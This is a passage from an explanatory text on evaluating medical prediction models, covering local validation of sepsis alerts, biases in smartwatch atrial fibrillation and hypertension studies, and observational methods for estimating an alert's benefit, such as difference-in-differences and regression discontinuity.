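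None of the Epic or Sepsis Watch studies followed accuracy over a long period of use. Wong and colleagues collected their data right after each health system switched to version 2, and the Emory data cover two months.

### One external validation or repeated local checks

External validation at several unrelated hospitals is the best way to learn whether a model still ranks patients well in new settings and how widely results vary, which no single hospital can find out by itself. But a fifth hospital could not have learned from the four-system study which threshold to use or what PPV to expect, and a study from 2024 may not describe patients in 2028. Wong and colleagues therefore want each health system to validate the model locally. Patel and colleagues recommend running a model silently before use, setting aside money for local validation and continued monitoring, and considering a local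 refit.

Small hospitals will struggle to follow this advice. Epic recommends refitting version 2 on at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits, according to Patel and colleagues. A hospital with 8,000 visits a year would need more than four years of records, and the oldest would reflect outdated practice. Refitting also takes expertise, staff and computing equipment, as Valan and colleagues point out.

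Rare conditions make this even harder. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) tested a supplier's model in two children's emergency departments and found that it performed worse than the supplier had reported. After the alert went live, the departments had 331,061 visits and 1,114 sepsis cases. At that rate, a hospital with 10,000 child visits a year would see about 34 cases and could estimate its sepsis rate only to within about a third.

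Some local checks take little work, though. If clinicians review the charts of 100 alerts and find 20 true cases, the PPV is 20%, give or take 8 percentage points, and they don't have to search for missed cases. Estimating sensitivity takes much more work, because reviewers must also look for cases among the many patients without an alert. A small hospital could reasonably set its threshold by the number of alerts its staff can answer, check the PPV on a sample every year, and rely on multi-site studies of similar hospitals for the rest. It could also pool its records with neighbouring hospitals, provided it also checks its own results. Version 1's AUROC varied from 0.54 to 0.72 within one network, and a pooled figure would have hidden the hospitals where the model was barely better than guessing.

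An editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study argued that health systems should support data scientists who can validate models locally, much as they support clinicians who adapt national guidelines to local patients. It added that more complex models might make local validation impossible for some hospitals, in which case developers should publish each model's accuracy, its inputs and the settings in which they tested it, or supply the code and data on request.

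## What data from wearable devices can and cannot show

Hospital records contain readings only from when a patient was with clinicians, while a watch or stick-on patch can take readings at home for months, including from people who feel well. Most research on these devices concerns atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. AF is hard to find in ordinary care because it often comes and goes without symptoms. Since 2025, some watches have also sent alerts about possible high blood pressure.

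### From a light signal to an alert

Most watches use photoplethysmography (PPG), which shines light into the skin and detects the changes in blood volume that each heartbeat causes. The software measures the time between pulses and checks for the kind of irregular rhythm typical of atrial fibrillation (AF). *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches*, a review, compares two rules for sending an alert. Apple's algorithm takes one-minute readings at intervals and requires at least five of six consecutive readings within 48 hours to be irregular. Fitbit's monitors more continuously and requires at least 30 minutes of irregular rhythm. Some watches can also take a short electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical signal that doctors use to diagnose AF. A chest patch records an ECG continuously for a week or two.

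Blood pressure is harder because PPG does not measure it. Apple (2025) explains how its hypertension feature works:

1. About every two hours, the watch collects a 60-second PPG signal. The software uses the motion sensor to keep only signals from when the wearer was sitting still.
2. A neural network turns each signal into a set of numerical features. Apple trained the network on a large collection of PPG signals without any blood pressure data.
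3. Simpler linear models, which Apple trained on people who also used a blood pressure cuff at home, turn the features into a risk score.
4. The software drops scores from sleep, averages the rest over 30 days and sends an alert if the average is above a threshold.

Someone who wears the watch for 12 waking hours a day would supply about six of these signals a day, or three hours of data a month, which is still far more than a yearly blood pressure check provides.

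Other algorithms try to forecast events. Sarwar (2026), in *The wearable on your wrist can predict blood pressure crisis events*, reports American Heart Association research in which consumer wearables helped predict episodes of dangerously high blood pressure up to three days ahead. These forecasts raise the same questions as sepsis scores about which warnings count as correct and how many false warnings a user gets for each correct one.

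### Gaps in the data and people who never appear in it

Wearable devices provide frequent readings only while people wear them. *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity* (2026) analyzes a cardiac rehabilitation study in which researchers gave 108 people an Apple Watch or a Fitbit and checked for recent data more than 70,000 times over six months. At 24% of the checks, the watch had recorded no heart rate in the previous half hour. The participants had volunteered and received a free watch, so ordinary users may have larger gaps.

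In a hospital record, a missing test often means that clinicians were not worried about the patient. A gap in watch data may mean that the watch was charging, loose or not being worn, or that the wearer was moving too much for a clean signal. These gaps can still be related to health, for example if people take the watch off when they feel ill.

Gaps also lower the chance of detecting a short episode. Suppose a person wears a watch for the same 12 hours each day, and the algorithm needs 30 minutes of irregular rhythm. An hour-long episode at a random time has a 50% chance of providing enough data, so even an algorithm that makes no mistakes would miss half of these episodes on average. An episode that lasts a whole day always provides enough data.

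Many people never appear in wearable data. The Heartline Study, a US trial of an Apple Watch programme for detecting AF, recruited people aged 65 or over who had an iPhone and Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. Hills, Korjian and colleagues (2026) report in *Direct-to-Participant Enrollment in a Virtual Trial* that people installed the study app 321,272 times and 34,244 enrolled. Of the 28,155 who gave their details, 93.0% were White and 2.7% were Black. Women made up 54.2%, more than in most heart trials, so recruiting through an app can widen participation in some ways and narrow it in others.

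Participants in small studies are also a selected group. *Continuous smartwatch monitoring after atrial fibrillation ablation* describes a Portuguese hospital that invited 23 patients to wear a smartwatch for a year after a catheter procedure on the heart. Patients needed a compatible phone and internet access, and had to be able to use the devices on their own. Three patients declined, all of them women, citing worry about the technology, discomfort and the look of the watch.

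### Verification bias

Suppose 100,000 people use a watch that checks for atrial fibrillation (AF), and 1% of them have AF. The watch has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99.5%.

| | AF | No AF | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified | 500 | 495 | 995 |
| Not notified | 500 | 98,505 | 99,005 |
| All users | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

About half of the 995 alerts are correct, so the PPV is about 50%. If the researchers then send a confirmatory test, such as an ECG patch, only to the people the watch notified, they can fill in the first row of the table. They can't tell how many people in the second row, who got no alert, have the condition. This is called verification bias, and it occurs when the result of the algorithm under study affects who gets the test that confirms or rules out the diagnosis.

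The researchers can't see the 500 missed cases, so they can't estimate sensitivity. If the watch had missed only 100 people, its sensitivity would be 83%, and if it had missed 4,500, it would be 10%. The first row would be the same either way. Specificity would be 99.5% in both cases, because nearly everyone without an alert is free of AF.

Researchers can address this directly by testing some people who got no alert. Only about five of every 1,000 such users would have AF, so the estimate would depend on a few missed cases, as it does with chart review. Testing a larger share of higher-risk users, such as older people, and weighting the results helps here too.

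### The Apple and Fitbit heart studies

Two very large studies showed that watch alerts could work outside the clinic, and both tested only people who had received an alert. In the Apple Heart Study, published in 2019, people enrolled through an app using their own phone and watch. Anyone who received an alert had a video consultation, and researchers then posted them an ECG patch to wear for up to a week. The Fitbit Heart Study followed in 2020 with a similar design.

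| | Apple Heart Study | Fitbit Heart Study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 419,297 | more than 400,000 |
| Age | mean 41 | median 47 |
| Women | 42% | 71% |
| Notified | 0.52% | 1% |
| Notified, aged 65 or over | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Notified people who completed the patch test | 21% | up to 25% |
| AF found by the patch | 34% | 32% |
| PPV of alerts while wearing the patch | 84% | 98% |

The Apple results come mainly from *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection*, and *Race Correction and Algorithmic Bias in Atrial Fibrillation Wearable Technologies* reports the Fitbit patch results.

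The last two rows measure different things. People wore the patch only after their first alert, and AF comes and goes, so a week of normal rhythm does not prove that the alert was false. The higher figures count only alerts that occurred while the person was wearing the patch, so both devices recorded the same moments. But people who receive another alert during that week probably have AF more often or for longer than others. For the Apple Watch, the PPV of a first alert is therefore likely between 34% and 84%.

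Most of the people who received alerts dropped out before the test. Of the 2,161 people the Apple Watch notified, nearly 950 had the video consultation and 658 were due to receive an ECG patch, according to the Journal for Clinical Studies' *Apple heart study*. Only 450 returned a patch with usable data, and 153 of those had atrial fibrillation (AF). The share with AF among everyone notified would be 7% if patches would have found it in none of the other 1,711 people, and 86% if they would have found it in all of them. Neither extreme is plausible, but the patch data alone can't narrow the range. People who felt unwell may have been more motivated to finish the study, or may have gone straight to their own doctor.

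### Newer studies with a test for everyone or a control group

Researchers can avoid verification bias by giving every participant the reference test. This is simple in hospital studies, because a nurse can take a standard ECG at the same time as the watch reading. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Apple Watch Electrocardiogram for Atrial Fibrillation*, a meta-analysis, combined 11 such studies with 4,241 participants. Of these participants, 47% had AF and only 28% were women, so they were very different from the people who buy watches.

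The positive predictive value (PPV) of a wearable's algorithm depends on how common the condition is among the people tested. *Accuracy of a Standalone Atrial Fibrillation Detection Algorithm* tested software on a Fitbit in 73 patients who had come to hospital to have their heart rhythm reset. Atrial fibrillation was present in half of the readings, and the software had a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 99% and a PPV of 99%. At a prevalence of 1%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 49%.

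The software also rejected 25% of the one-minute readings for poor quality, and the 95% sensitivity excludes these. Counting them as misses lowers sensitivity to 71%. Taking several readings in a row and using the majority result left only 5% of the sets of readings unusable, and sensitivity was 93% even with those counted as misses.

Implanted heart monitors record day and night at home, so they can serve as a reference test for wearables. In *Accuracy of the Apple watch for detection of AF*, Wasserlauf, Vogel and colleagues (2023) gave people with implanted monitors a watch for six months and compared the two sets of recordings. All participants had a history of atrial fibrillation (AF), but the FDA has cleared the watch's alerts only for people without one.

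*Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* (Uhe, 2026) describes a pilot study that used the same approach in patients with a recent stroke. It enrolled 155 patients and randomly assigned 60 to an Apple Watch or a PulseOn device. Longer episodes of atrial fibrillation (AF) were easier to detect. Patients who charged their device less often also wore it longer and had more of their AF detected. The two devices did not differ significantly, although a study of this size could miss a moderate difference.

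This result means that a watch's sensitivity depends on how long the AF episodes last. If people with known AF have long episodes and undiagnosed people have short ones, sensitivity measured in the first group will be too high for the second. A useful study would report sensitivity by episode length, along with how many hours people wore the watch.

A randomised trial can show how many extra cases a watch finds, but not how many it misses. *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026) reports the results of EQUAL, a trial of 437 Dutch patients aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke. After six months, doctors had diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 21 of the 219 patients randomised to wear a watch (9.6%) and in 5 of the 218 randomised to ordinary care (2.3%). That is one extra diagnosis for every 14 people given a watch.

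Details in TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* help explain these numbers. Apple lent the watches, and the researchers asked patients to wear them for at least 12 hours a day. Trained nurses reviewed each ECG within 24 hours. Of the 37 patients with at least one ECG first labelled as AF, 20 had it, a positive predictive value of 54%. In the watch group, 57% of the patients diagnosed had no symptoms, while every patient diagnosed in the control group had them. Someone who buys a watch and has no nurse to check the recordings can't expect the same results.

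AMALFI, a British trial, tested a 14-day ECG patch instead of a watch. Researchers searched the electronic records of 27 general practices for older patients at moderate to high risk of stroke, and randomised 5,040 of them to usual care or to receive the patch by post. The patch modestly increased AF diagnoses and the use of blood thinners over the long term, according to the American College of Cardiology's *AMALFI* (2025). The patients had a mean age of 78, compared with 41 in the Apple Heart Study, so they were far more likely to have AF.

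Neither trial shows whether finding more AF prevents strokes, and EQUAL was too small to detect such an effect. Uhe notes that nobody has yet shown that more intensive monitoring reduces repeat strokes, and that blood thinners can cause bleeding.

### The hypertension alerts that the FDA cleared in 2025

The FDA cleared Apple's hypertension notifications in September 2025 for people aged 22 or over who are not pregnant and have no diagnosis of hypertension. For the validation study, Apple enrolled 2,229 adults without a diagnosis. Some had no known risk factors, and others were at risk because of past blood pressure readings or other factors. Participants wore the watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure twice a day with an upper-arm cuff. They counted as having hypertension if their cuff readings averaged at least 130 mmHg systolic or 80 mmHg diastolic.

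Because everyone used the cuff, this study does not have the verification bias of the Apple Heart Study. But Apple left out 366 participants (16%) who lacked enough watch or cuff data or had seriously broken the protocol, so the results cover only the remaining 1,863.

| Average blood pressure at home | Participants | Share with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 970 | 4.7% |
| Elevated | 308 | 17.2% |
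| Stage 1 hypertension | 304 | 29.6% |
| Stage 2 hypertension | 281 | 53.7% |

Overall sensitivity was 41.2% and specificity was 92.3%, but both depend on case mix. If three-quarters of the people with hypertension had the milder stage 1, instead of about half, sensitivity would be about 36%.

### What an alert means at different ages

An alert multiplies the odds of hypertension by 5.4 (41.2% divided by 7.7%), and the absence of an alert multiplies them by 0.64. A person's odds after either result also depend on their odds beforehand, so researchers led by the universities of Utah and Pennsylvania applied Apple's figures to a national survey of American adults with no known hypertension. The sample had 3,983 people, according to TechTarget. University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* (2026) reports the results.

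| Group | Chance of hypertension before | After an alert | After no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 or over | 45% | 81% | 34% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |

Among 1,000 people under 30, the watch would correctly alert 58 to hypertension, falsely alert 66 and miss 82 who have it. Among 1,000 people aged 60 or over, it would correctly alert 185, falsely alert 42 and miss 265. A person aged 60 or over who gets no alert still has a one in three chance of hypertension.

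An alert is therefore a reasonable prompt to measure blood pressure with a cuff, but not getting one is a poor reason to skip the measurement. The Independent's *Warning issued over Apple Watch blood pressure alert* quotes a similar criticism from experts who wrote an editorial on the analysis, who said that screening tests should be good at ruling out a disease. Apple had already written in its 2025 paper that the feature differs from a screening test, and that users are reminded during setup that it will not notify everyone with hypertension.

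These calculations assume that the watch is equally accurate at every age, but in Apple's results, sensitivity was lower and specificity higher in people under 60 than in older people. As an illustration, sensitivity might be 30% and specificity 96% in the youngest group, and 55% and 85% in the oldest. The chance of hypertension after an alert would then be 55% for the youngest group and 75% for the oldest, a smaller gap than in the table.

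The analysis also covers a single 30-day period, but the watch repeats its assessment every 30 days. If errors were independent from month to month, 62% of people without hypertension would get at least one false alert within a year. The real share is probably much lower, because whatever triggers a person's false alert one month is likely to be present the next month too. A 30-day study can't measure that share, which requires a validation that lasts as long as people use the feature.

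### Skin tone, movement and changes to the device

PPG depends on light passing through skin, and darker skin absorbs more of it. *Race Correction and Algorithmic Bias* describes PPG as less accurate for some skin tones and criticises the Fitbit Heart Study for checking whether its results were consistent across age groups but not across racial groups. Apple checked its hypertension feature by skin tone and race, and reports no clinically meaningful difference after adjusting for age, weight, blood pressure and other factors.

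Apple's published percentages leave room for doubt about whether the watch works as well on darker skin. People with the two darkest skin types made up 15.1% of those enrolled but only 12.2% of those analyzed. This means the analysis left out about 109 of 337 people with darker skin (32%), compared with about 14% of everyone else. Apple does not give the reasons by group. If poor signals were responsible, the comparison covers only the people with darker skin on whom the watch worked well. The loss may not matter if people had missed cuff readings. About 227 people with darker skin remained, and if 31% of them had hypertension, as in the whole group, the margin of error on the watch's sensitivity for them would be about 11 percentage points either way.

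The same table also contains an error. It lists women as 43.1% of those who enrolled and 54.5% of those in the analysis, which would mean 961 women enrolled but 1,015 were analysed. The skin tone figures may be sound, but Apple should publish the number of people it excluded from each group.

Movement can also distort readings. Software that keeps only readings taken at rest, as Apple's hypertension feature does, avoids some of these errors but leaves less data on people who are rarely still, such as those with physical jobs or a tremor.

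Hardware also differs between models, so results for one model are weak evidence about another, especially in people whose signals are hard to read. EQUAL used Apple Watch Series 5 and 8, the stroke study used Series 10, and the hypertension feature needs Series 9 or later, or Ultra 2 or later. AppleInsider's *Apple Watch heart rate accuracy vs. rivals* (2026) reports that Apple's comparison of heart rate accuracy, published in September 2026, ranked its Series 12 ahead of all other wearables, though some rivals were close under certain test conditions.

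Software can change during a study without the participants or researchers noticing. Apple says it locked its hypertension algorithm after development, so the algorithm does not learn from new data, but a company can still release a new version. According to Innolitics' summary of the FDA file, the watch scores the signals, and the phone combines the scores and sends the alert. An update to either device could therefore alter the results.

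Suppose an update halfway through an AF study raises specificity from 99.0% to 99.5%. With 100,000 users, 1% prevalence and 50% sensitivity in each half, the PPV would be 34% before the update and 50% after it. A study that pooled the two halves would report 40%, which is wrong for both versions. Watches also update at different times, so comparing early and late alerts would not fully separate the versions.

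Researchers can deal with this by recording the device model and software version with every reading and reporting accuracy for each model and version. If the manufacturer lets them keep the raw signals, they can also run one fixed version of the algorithm on all the data.

### Linking device data to health records

Watch data contain no diagnoses, but researchers can get them by linking the data to EHRs or insurance claims. Linked records can show which users already had AF when they joined a study. The Apple Heart Study relied on self-reports for this. Linked records can also show who later had a stroke or started blood thinners, without a clinic visit for the study. Heartline, for example, required participants to agree to a link with their Medicare claims, as MacRumors (2020) reported when recruitment opened.

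Data recorded before a study begins can also be useful. *Assessing the feasibility of using smartphone data to identify risk* describes a study of 157 British patients with a rare disease of the lung arteries. The researchers linked the patients' clinical records to their phone and watch data, including several years of past data where patients had stored them. The past data might show whether a patient's activity was falling before diagnosis, information that no hospital record would contain.

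Linking device data to health records can reduce verification bias, because the records cover users with and without an alert, but only to the extent that ordinary care finds the cases the device missed. In EQUAL, ordinary care found 5 cases of AF in six months, compared with 21 in a group of the same size with watches. If doctors find a quarter of the 500 cases that the watch missed in the example above, the records will show 125 of them. Sensitivity will appear to be 500 out of 625, or 80%, when it is really 50%. Longer follow-up would reveal more of the missed cases, but it would also include people who developed AF only after the watch had stopped checking them.

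The record is also more complete for people who received an alert, because the alert leads them to see a doctor who orders tests. Outcome labels from hospital data are already weak, and linking them to wearable data adds this new source of weakness.

Linking wearable data to health records does not make the users more representative either, since people must own a device and agree to share both sets of data. AMALFI started from general practice records, so its researchers knew the age, diagnoses and past strokes of everyone eligible, including those who never replied, and could measure how the volunteers differed from the rest. Researchers testing a watch algorithm could recruit in the same way, lend watches to people without one, and post patches to everyone who gets an alert and to a random sample of those who don't.

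## Estimating a model's benefit without randomisation

A watch that correctly detects atrial fibrillation, or a hospital alert that correctly predicts sepsis, can prevent a stroke or a death only if someone sees the alert, acts on it and delivers a treatment that works. A randomised trial is the most direct way to find out whether that happens, but hospitals often switch a model on for everybody and ask later whether it helped. Researchers then have to estimate its benefit from records of routine care.

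### From score to benefit

Suppose that 1,000 patients would die of sepsis under usual care, and their hospital installs an alert.

| Step | Share who get through | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| The model runs and flags the patient in time | 60% | 600 |
| A clinician sees the alert in time | 80% | 480 |
| The clinician decides on treatment they would not otherwise have given by then | 50% | 240 |
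| Staff deliver the treatment | 75% | 180 |
| The treatment prevents the death | 20% | 36 |

The alert prevents only 3.6% of the deaths, although the shares at most steps look reasonable. Because the shares multiply, raising any one of them by half prevents half as many deaths again. The alert would prevent 54 deaths if the model flagged 90% of these patients instead of 60%, or if clinicians changed treatment after 75% of the alerts they saw instead of 50%. The clinicians' share can be hard to raise when doctors have already acted. In most cases at Michigan, they had acted before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

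A benefit this small is hard to detect. In a group of patients with a 10% death rate, the alert would lower the rate to about 9.6%. By the formula given earlier for hold-out sets, researchers would need about 52,000 patients with the alert and as many without it for the expected difference to just reach significance. Readers can also use the chain to check large reported benefits, by asking whether enough patients got through each step to produce them.

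### Why "model used" is not one treatment

A drug study can compare people who took a drug with people who didn't. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, argue that a comparison labelled "model-guided care versus usual care" is incomplete, because it leaves open how clinicians respond to the model and whether patients receive the treatment their clinicians intended. Yang and colleagues separate four things that can differ for the same patient:

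- **M**, whether the model's recommendation entered the clinician's decision
- **R**, the recommendation itself, which is to treat if the predicted risk reaches a threshold
- **D**, the treatment the clinician intended
- **A**, the treatment the patient received

They then define five strategies, one of which is care without the model. In the other four, clinicians either follow every recommendation or may modify it, and staff either carry out every decision or face the usual obstacles, such as a shortage of beds or a patient who declines. The value of a strategy g is V(g) = E[Y^g], the average outcome if the whole target population received care under g, and the effect of one strategy compared with another is the difference between their values. A software supplier might calculate the benefit by assuming that every alert leads to treatment, but a hospital that buys the software will get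 the strategy with modifications and obstacles, which has a different value.

Even the share of recommendations that clinicians follow does not define a strategy, because the same share can produce different benefits. Yang and colleagues give an example with two groups of equal size, in which the model recommends treatment for everyone. Treatment lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 20 percentage points in group H and does nothing in group L. If clinicians follow 70% of recommendations overall, the number of bad outcomes they prevent in 1,000 patients depends on which recommendations they follow. They prevent 90 if they follow 90% in group H and 50% in group L, but 50 if those percentages are reversed.

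Researchers need to specify the strategy for using a model, including the care that follows its predictions, before they estimate that strategy's effect. Otherwise, two hospitals could run the same model at the same threshold and correctly report opposite results because they provide different care.

Hospital records usually contain the treatment received and the outcome, but not whether the clinician considered the model's score or what the clinician intended. Researchers can often recompute the model's recommendation later, but comparing it with the treatment doesn't show whether the model influenced the clinician. The clinician may have chosen the recommended treatment without the model, or offered it because of the model and had the patient refuse. A log that records only that the score appeared on a screen is also ambiguous. If the hospital never installed the model, its records contain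 no information on how its clinicians would respond to it, so researchers have to take that from other sources or assume it.

The framework is conceptual and doesn't supply an estimation method. It covers only a single yes-or-no treatment decision. A sepsis model that produces a new score every 15 minutes would need more elaborate strategies, such as "examine the patient within an hour of the first alert and ignore repeats for eight hours".

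### Before and after: the Epic Deterioration Index in New Jersey

The simplest design compares outcomes before and after a hospital installs a model. A large recent example is the Epic Deterioration Index, which predicts whether a hospital patient will become critically ill. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes the rules under which RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey health system, introduced the index. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes from 31 items in the record. If the score exceeds 60, the software messages the phones of the rapid response team, critical care staff who go to the bedside. It does not send the message if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

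Nahass, Hanna and colleagues (NEJM AI, July 2026) evaluated the programme in 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the rollout, and that the risk-adjusted odds of death were 18% lower. The rapid response team was called in 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

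With a starting death rate of 23.1%, an 18% fall in the odds of death lowers the rate to about 19.8%, a 14% fall in risk. The unadjusted rates correspond to a 24% fall in odds, so measured differences between the earlier and later patients account for about a quarter of the apparent benefit, and unmeasured differences could account for more.

The size of the fall in deaths is another reason for caution. Calls to the rapid response team rose by about 12 per 100 stays, and deaths fell by about 3.3 per 100 after adjustment. If the extra calls produced the whole fall, more than one in four of them prevented a death, which would be remarkable for a bedside visit. Some of the benefit may have come from teams arriving earlier for patients they would have seen anyway. RWJBarnabas Health credits the combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and messages to the teams, so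 the study can't isolate the score's contribution.

Several things besides the programme could also have lowered the death rate:

- **Other changes at the same time.** The health system was still installing Epic's record software while it introduced the index, and expected to finish in October 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review. If hospitals were still getting used to new software during the earlier period, care may have improved as staff learned it.
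- **A change in who counts as high-risk.** The score depends partly on vital signs and nursing assessments. If trained staff recorded these more often, more patients with milder illness might have crossed 60. Adding 330 patients with a 5% death rate to 1,000 with a 23.1% rate brings the average down to 18.6% without saving anyone. Risk adjustment corrects this only as far as the record captures how ill each patient was.
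- **Deaths elsewhere.** A rapid response visit can lead to a conversation about hospice. A patient who then dies in a hospice no longer counts as a hospital death.

None of these is known to have happened, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule them out.

Researchers can remove some of these explanations with a comparison group that never received the alert. Suppose deaths fall from 10% to 8% on wards with an alert and from 10% to 9% on wards without one. The difference-in-differences estimate of the alert's effect is a reduction of one percentage point, because deaths also fell by one point on the wards without it. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of such studies, describes a Canadian evaluation of this kind. Verma and colleagues studied CHARTwatch, another deterioration alert, in 13,649 general medicine admissions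 and used 8,470 admissions to specialist units without the alert as the comparison.

This design assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the alert. That assumption fails if, for example, the hospital also hired more nurses for the general wards only. RWJBarnabas introduced the index at one hospital before the other ten, so the ten could have served as a comparison for the first, though the rapid rollout left little time to compare them.

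Doubts about uncontrolled comparisons apply to early warning scores in general. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of reviews, reports that the evidence for fewer unexpected deaths comes largely from non-randomised studies of varied design. Randomised evidence shows no clear reduction in unplanned intensive care admissions.

### Matched comparison: a diabetes risk calculator

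Researchers can instead compare patients exposed to a model with similar unexposed patients from the same period. They often estimate each patient's propensity score, the probability of exposure given the patient's recorded characteristics, and pair each exposed patient with an unexposed one who has nearly the same score.

*Effect of Using Personalized Estimates of Diabetes Risk During Primary Care Visits* (Olchanski, Skiro and colleagues, 2026) used this design at Premier Medical Associates, a medical group near Pittsburgh. The study's calculator estimates the chance that someone with prediabetes (raised blood sugar below the threshold for diabetes) will develop type 2 diabetes within three years, and how much they would benefit from a year-long lifestyle programme or the drug metformin. Nurses ran it the day before a visit and gave the result to the clinician.

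The researchers matched 221 of the group's patients to 221 from other practices in the same health network that did not have the calculator, using 15 characteristics that included age, body mass index, past health care use and the calculator's prediction. Within three years, 43 of the calculator group (19.5%) and 61 of the comparison group (27.6%) developed diabetes (p = 0.042). One more case in the calculator group would have raised the p-value above 0.05, and the confidence interval for the 8-point difference runs from almost zero to about 16 points.

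The practice also recorded the intermediate steps, which is rare and useful. After 20 months, staff had calculated a risk for 82% of about 2,500 patients with prediabetes. Clinicians responded to the scores by referring patients to the lifestyle programme or prescribing metformin. They did so for 74% of patients in the top quarter of risk, 19% in the middle half and 8% in the bottom quarter. But of 487 patients referred in the first three months, only 124 phoned the programme and 64 (13%) enrolled.

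These figures can show whether the treatments could account for the result. About 30% of all patients received a referral or a prescription. In the top quarter, 71% of these were referrals. If that split held at every level of risk, and 13% of referrals led to enrolment, then about 3% of patients joined the programme and 9% were prescribed metformin. The highest predicted risk in the calculator group was 61%. Even if all the treated 12% had that risk, and treatment prevented every case, diabetes would fall by about 7 percentage points, less than the 8 observed.

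The bound is rough because the treatment figures come from the whole practice, not the 221 matched patients. Based on this calculation, chance or differences between the practices probably produced part of the gap. Olchanski and colleagues suggest that discussing risk with patients may itself have changed their habits, which is also possible.

The groups were not matched on income, and 29% of the comparison group lived in low-income areas, compared with 19% of the calculator group. This difference exceeded the researchers' cut-off for a negligible imbalance. High blood pressure and high cholesterol were also slightly more common in the comparison group. The blood test that established prediabetes could be up to two years old in the comparison group but no more than a year old at Premier, so a few more of the comparison patients may already have had undetected diabetes at the start.

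Matching on more characteristics would help with some of this, but not with the main problem, which is that all the exposed patients attended one group of offices. The researchers describe that group as high-performing, and it had also trained its staff and redesigned its visits. Matching individual patients cannot separate the effect of the calculator from the effect of the practice that chose to adopt it. Olchanski and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the ideal study would randomise patients within the same practices.

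### Target trial emulation

In target trial emulation, researchers write the protocol of the randomised trial they would have liked to run, then follow it as closely as the records allow. The protocol states who is eligible, which strategies they are comparing, when follow-up starts, what outcome they measure and how they will analyse it. The main benefit of target trial emulation is that it prevents mistakes about time.

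Suppose 1,050 patients trigger a sepsis alert, and 50 of them die within four hours, before anyone has responded. Staff examine 500 of the remaining 1,000 at the four-hour mark, but the examination is useless, so 10% of each half die later. A researcher who compares "alert answered" with "alert not answered" finds 50 deaths among 500 patients in the first group (10%) and 100 deaths among 550 in the second (18%). The useless examination seems to cut the death rate by almost half, because patients had to survive four hours to enter the first group. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias.

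A trial would avoid this mistake because it would assign each patient to a strategy at the moment of the alert. To emulate it, researchers start every patient's follow-up at the alert and compare strategies such as "examine within four hours" and "do not examine within four hours". A patient who dies in the second hour without having been examined was still following both strategies, so the death counts under both. When a patient's care departs from a strategy, researchers remove the patient from that arm from then on and use inverse-probability weighting to correct for the removal, under the assumptions described earlier.

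The method still gives a biased answer if the records leave out some of the reasons for treatment. Yang and colleagues advise researchers to define the target strategy and check that the records describe each step well enough before choosing an estimation method. Many hospitals would fail that check because they don't record who considered an alert.

### Regression discontinuity: patients on either side of the threshold

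An alert threshold creates something close to an experiment. A patient who scores 61 triggers an alert and a patient who scores 59 does not, although the difference between them may be one heart rate reading. Regression discontinuity compares outcomes just above and just below the threshold. If R is the score, c the threshold and Y the outcome, the effect is the jump

effect at c = lim(r↓c) E[Y | R = r] − lim(r↑c) E[Y | R = r]

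The first term is the average outcome as scores approach the threshold from above, and the second is the average as they approach it from below. Suppose the risk of death rises smoothly with the score and approaches 20% just below the threshold of 60, but is 17% just above it. In this example, the alert lowers the risk of death at the threshold by three percentage points. Comparing everyone who had an alert with everyone who did not would make the alert appear to increase the risk of death, because patients with high scores are sicker.

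*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) applied this design to the Epic Deterioration Index on four general medicine units of one academic hospital, where an alert prompted nurses and physicians to review the patient together. Of 9,938 patients admitted between January 2021 and November 2022, 963 entered the main analysis. At the threshold, the alert was associated with a 10.4 percentage point fall (confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1) in escalations of care, meaning a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. Measured patient characteristics did not jump at the threshold, which supports the assumption that patients on either side were alike.

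This is stronger evidence of an effect than the New Jersey study offers, because a gradual improvement in care affects patients on both sides of the threshold. But the interval is wide, and the outcome is hard to interpret. This study counts a call to the rapid response team as a bad event, whereas the New Jersey alert was meant to prompt such calls. Escalations would fall without any change in patients' health if doctors who had just reviewed a patient felt less need to call the team.

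The estimate also applies only to patients near the threshold. Every patient who scores 95 triggers an alert, so there are no similar patients without an alert to compare them with, and the effect on them could be larger or smaller. It could be smaller, for example, because staff may already be at the bedside of a patient who scores 95 but may not have worried about one who scores 61. This limit matters less to a hospital deciding whether to move its threshold slightly, because that decision affects only patients near the threshold.

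The design fails if something else changes at the same score, such as a second protocol that starts at 60, or if staff can control which side of the threshold a patient lands on, for example by delaying the entry of an abnormal reading to avoid an alert. With repeated scores, researchers need to choose one that the alert could not have influenced. The highest score of a stay is a poor choice, because an alert that helps a patient may keep their score from rising as high as it otherwise would.

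RWJBarnabas could use the same method on its own records by comparing patients whose scores peaked just below 60 before any alert with patients whose first alert came just above 60. If the death rate showed no jump at that threshold, the fall in mortality probably came from something other than the alerts.

### When the model or threshold changes during the study

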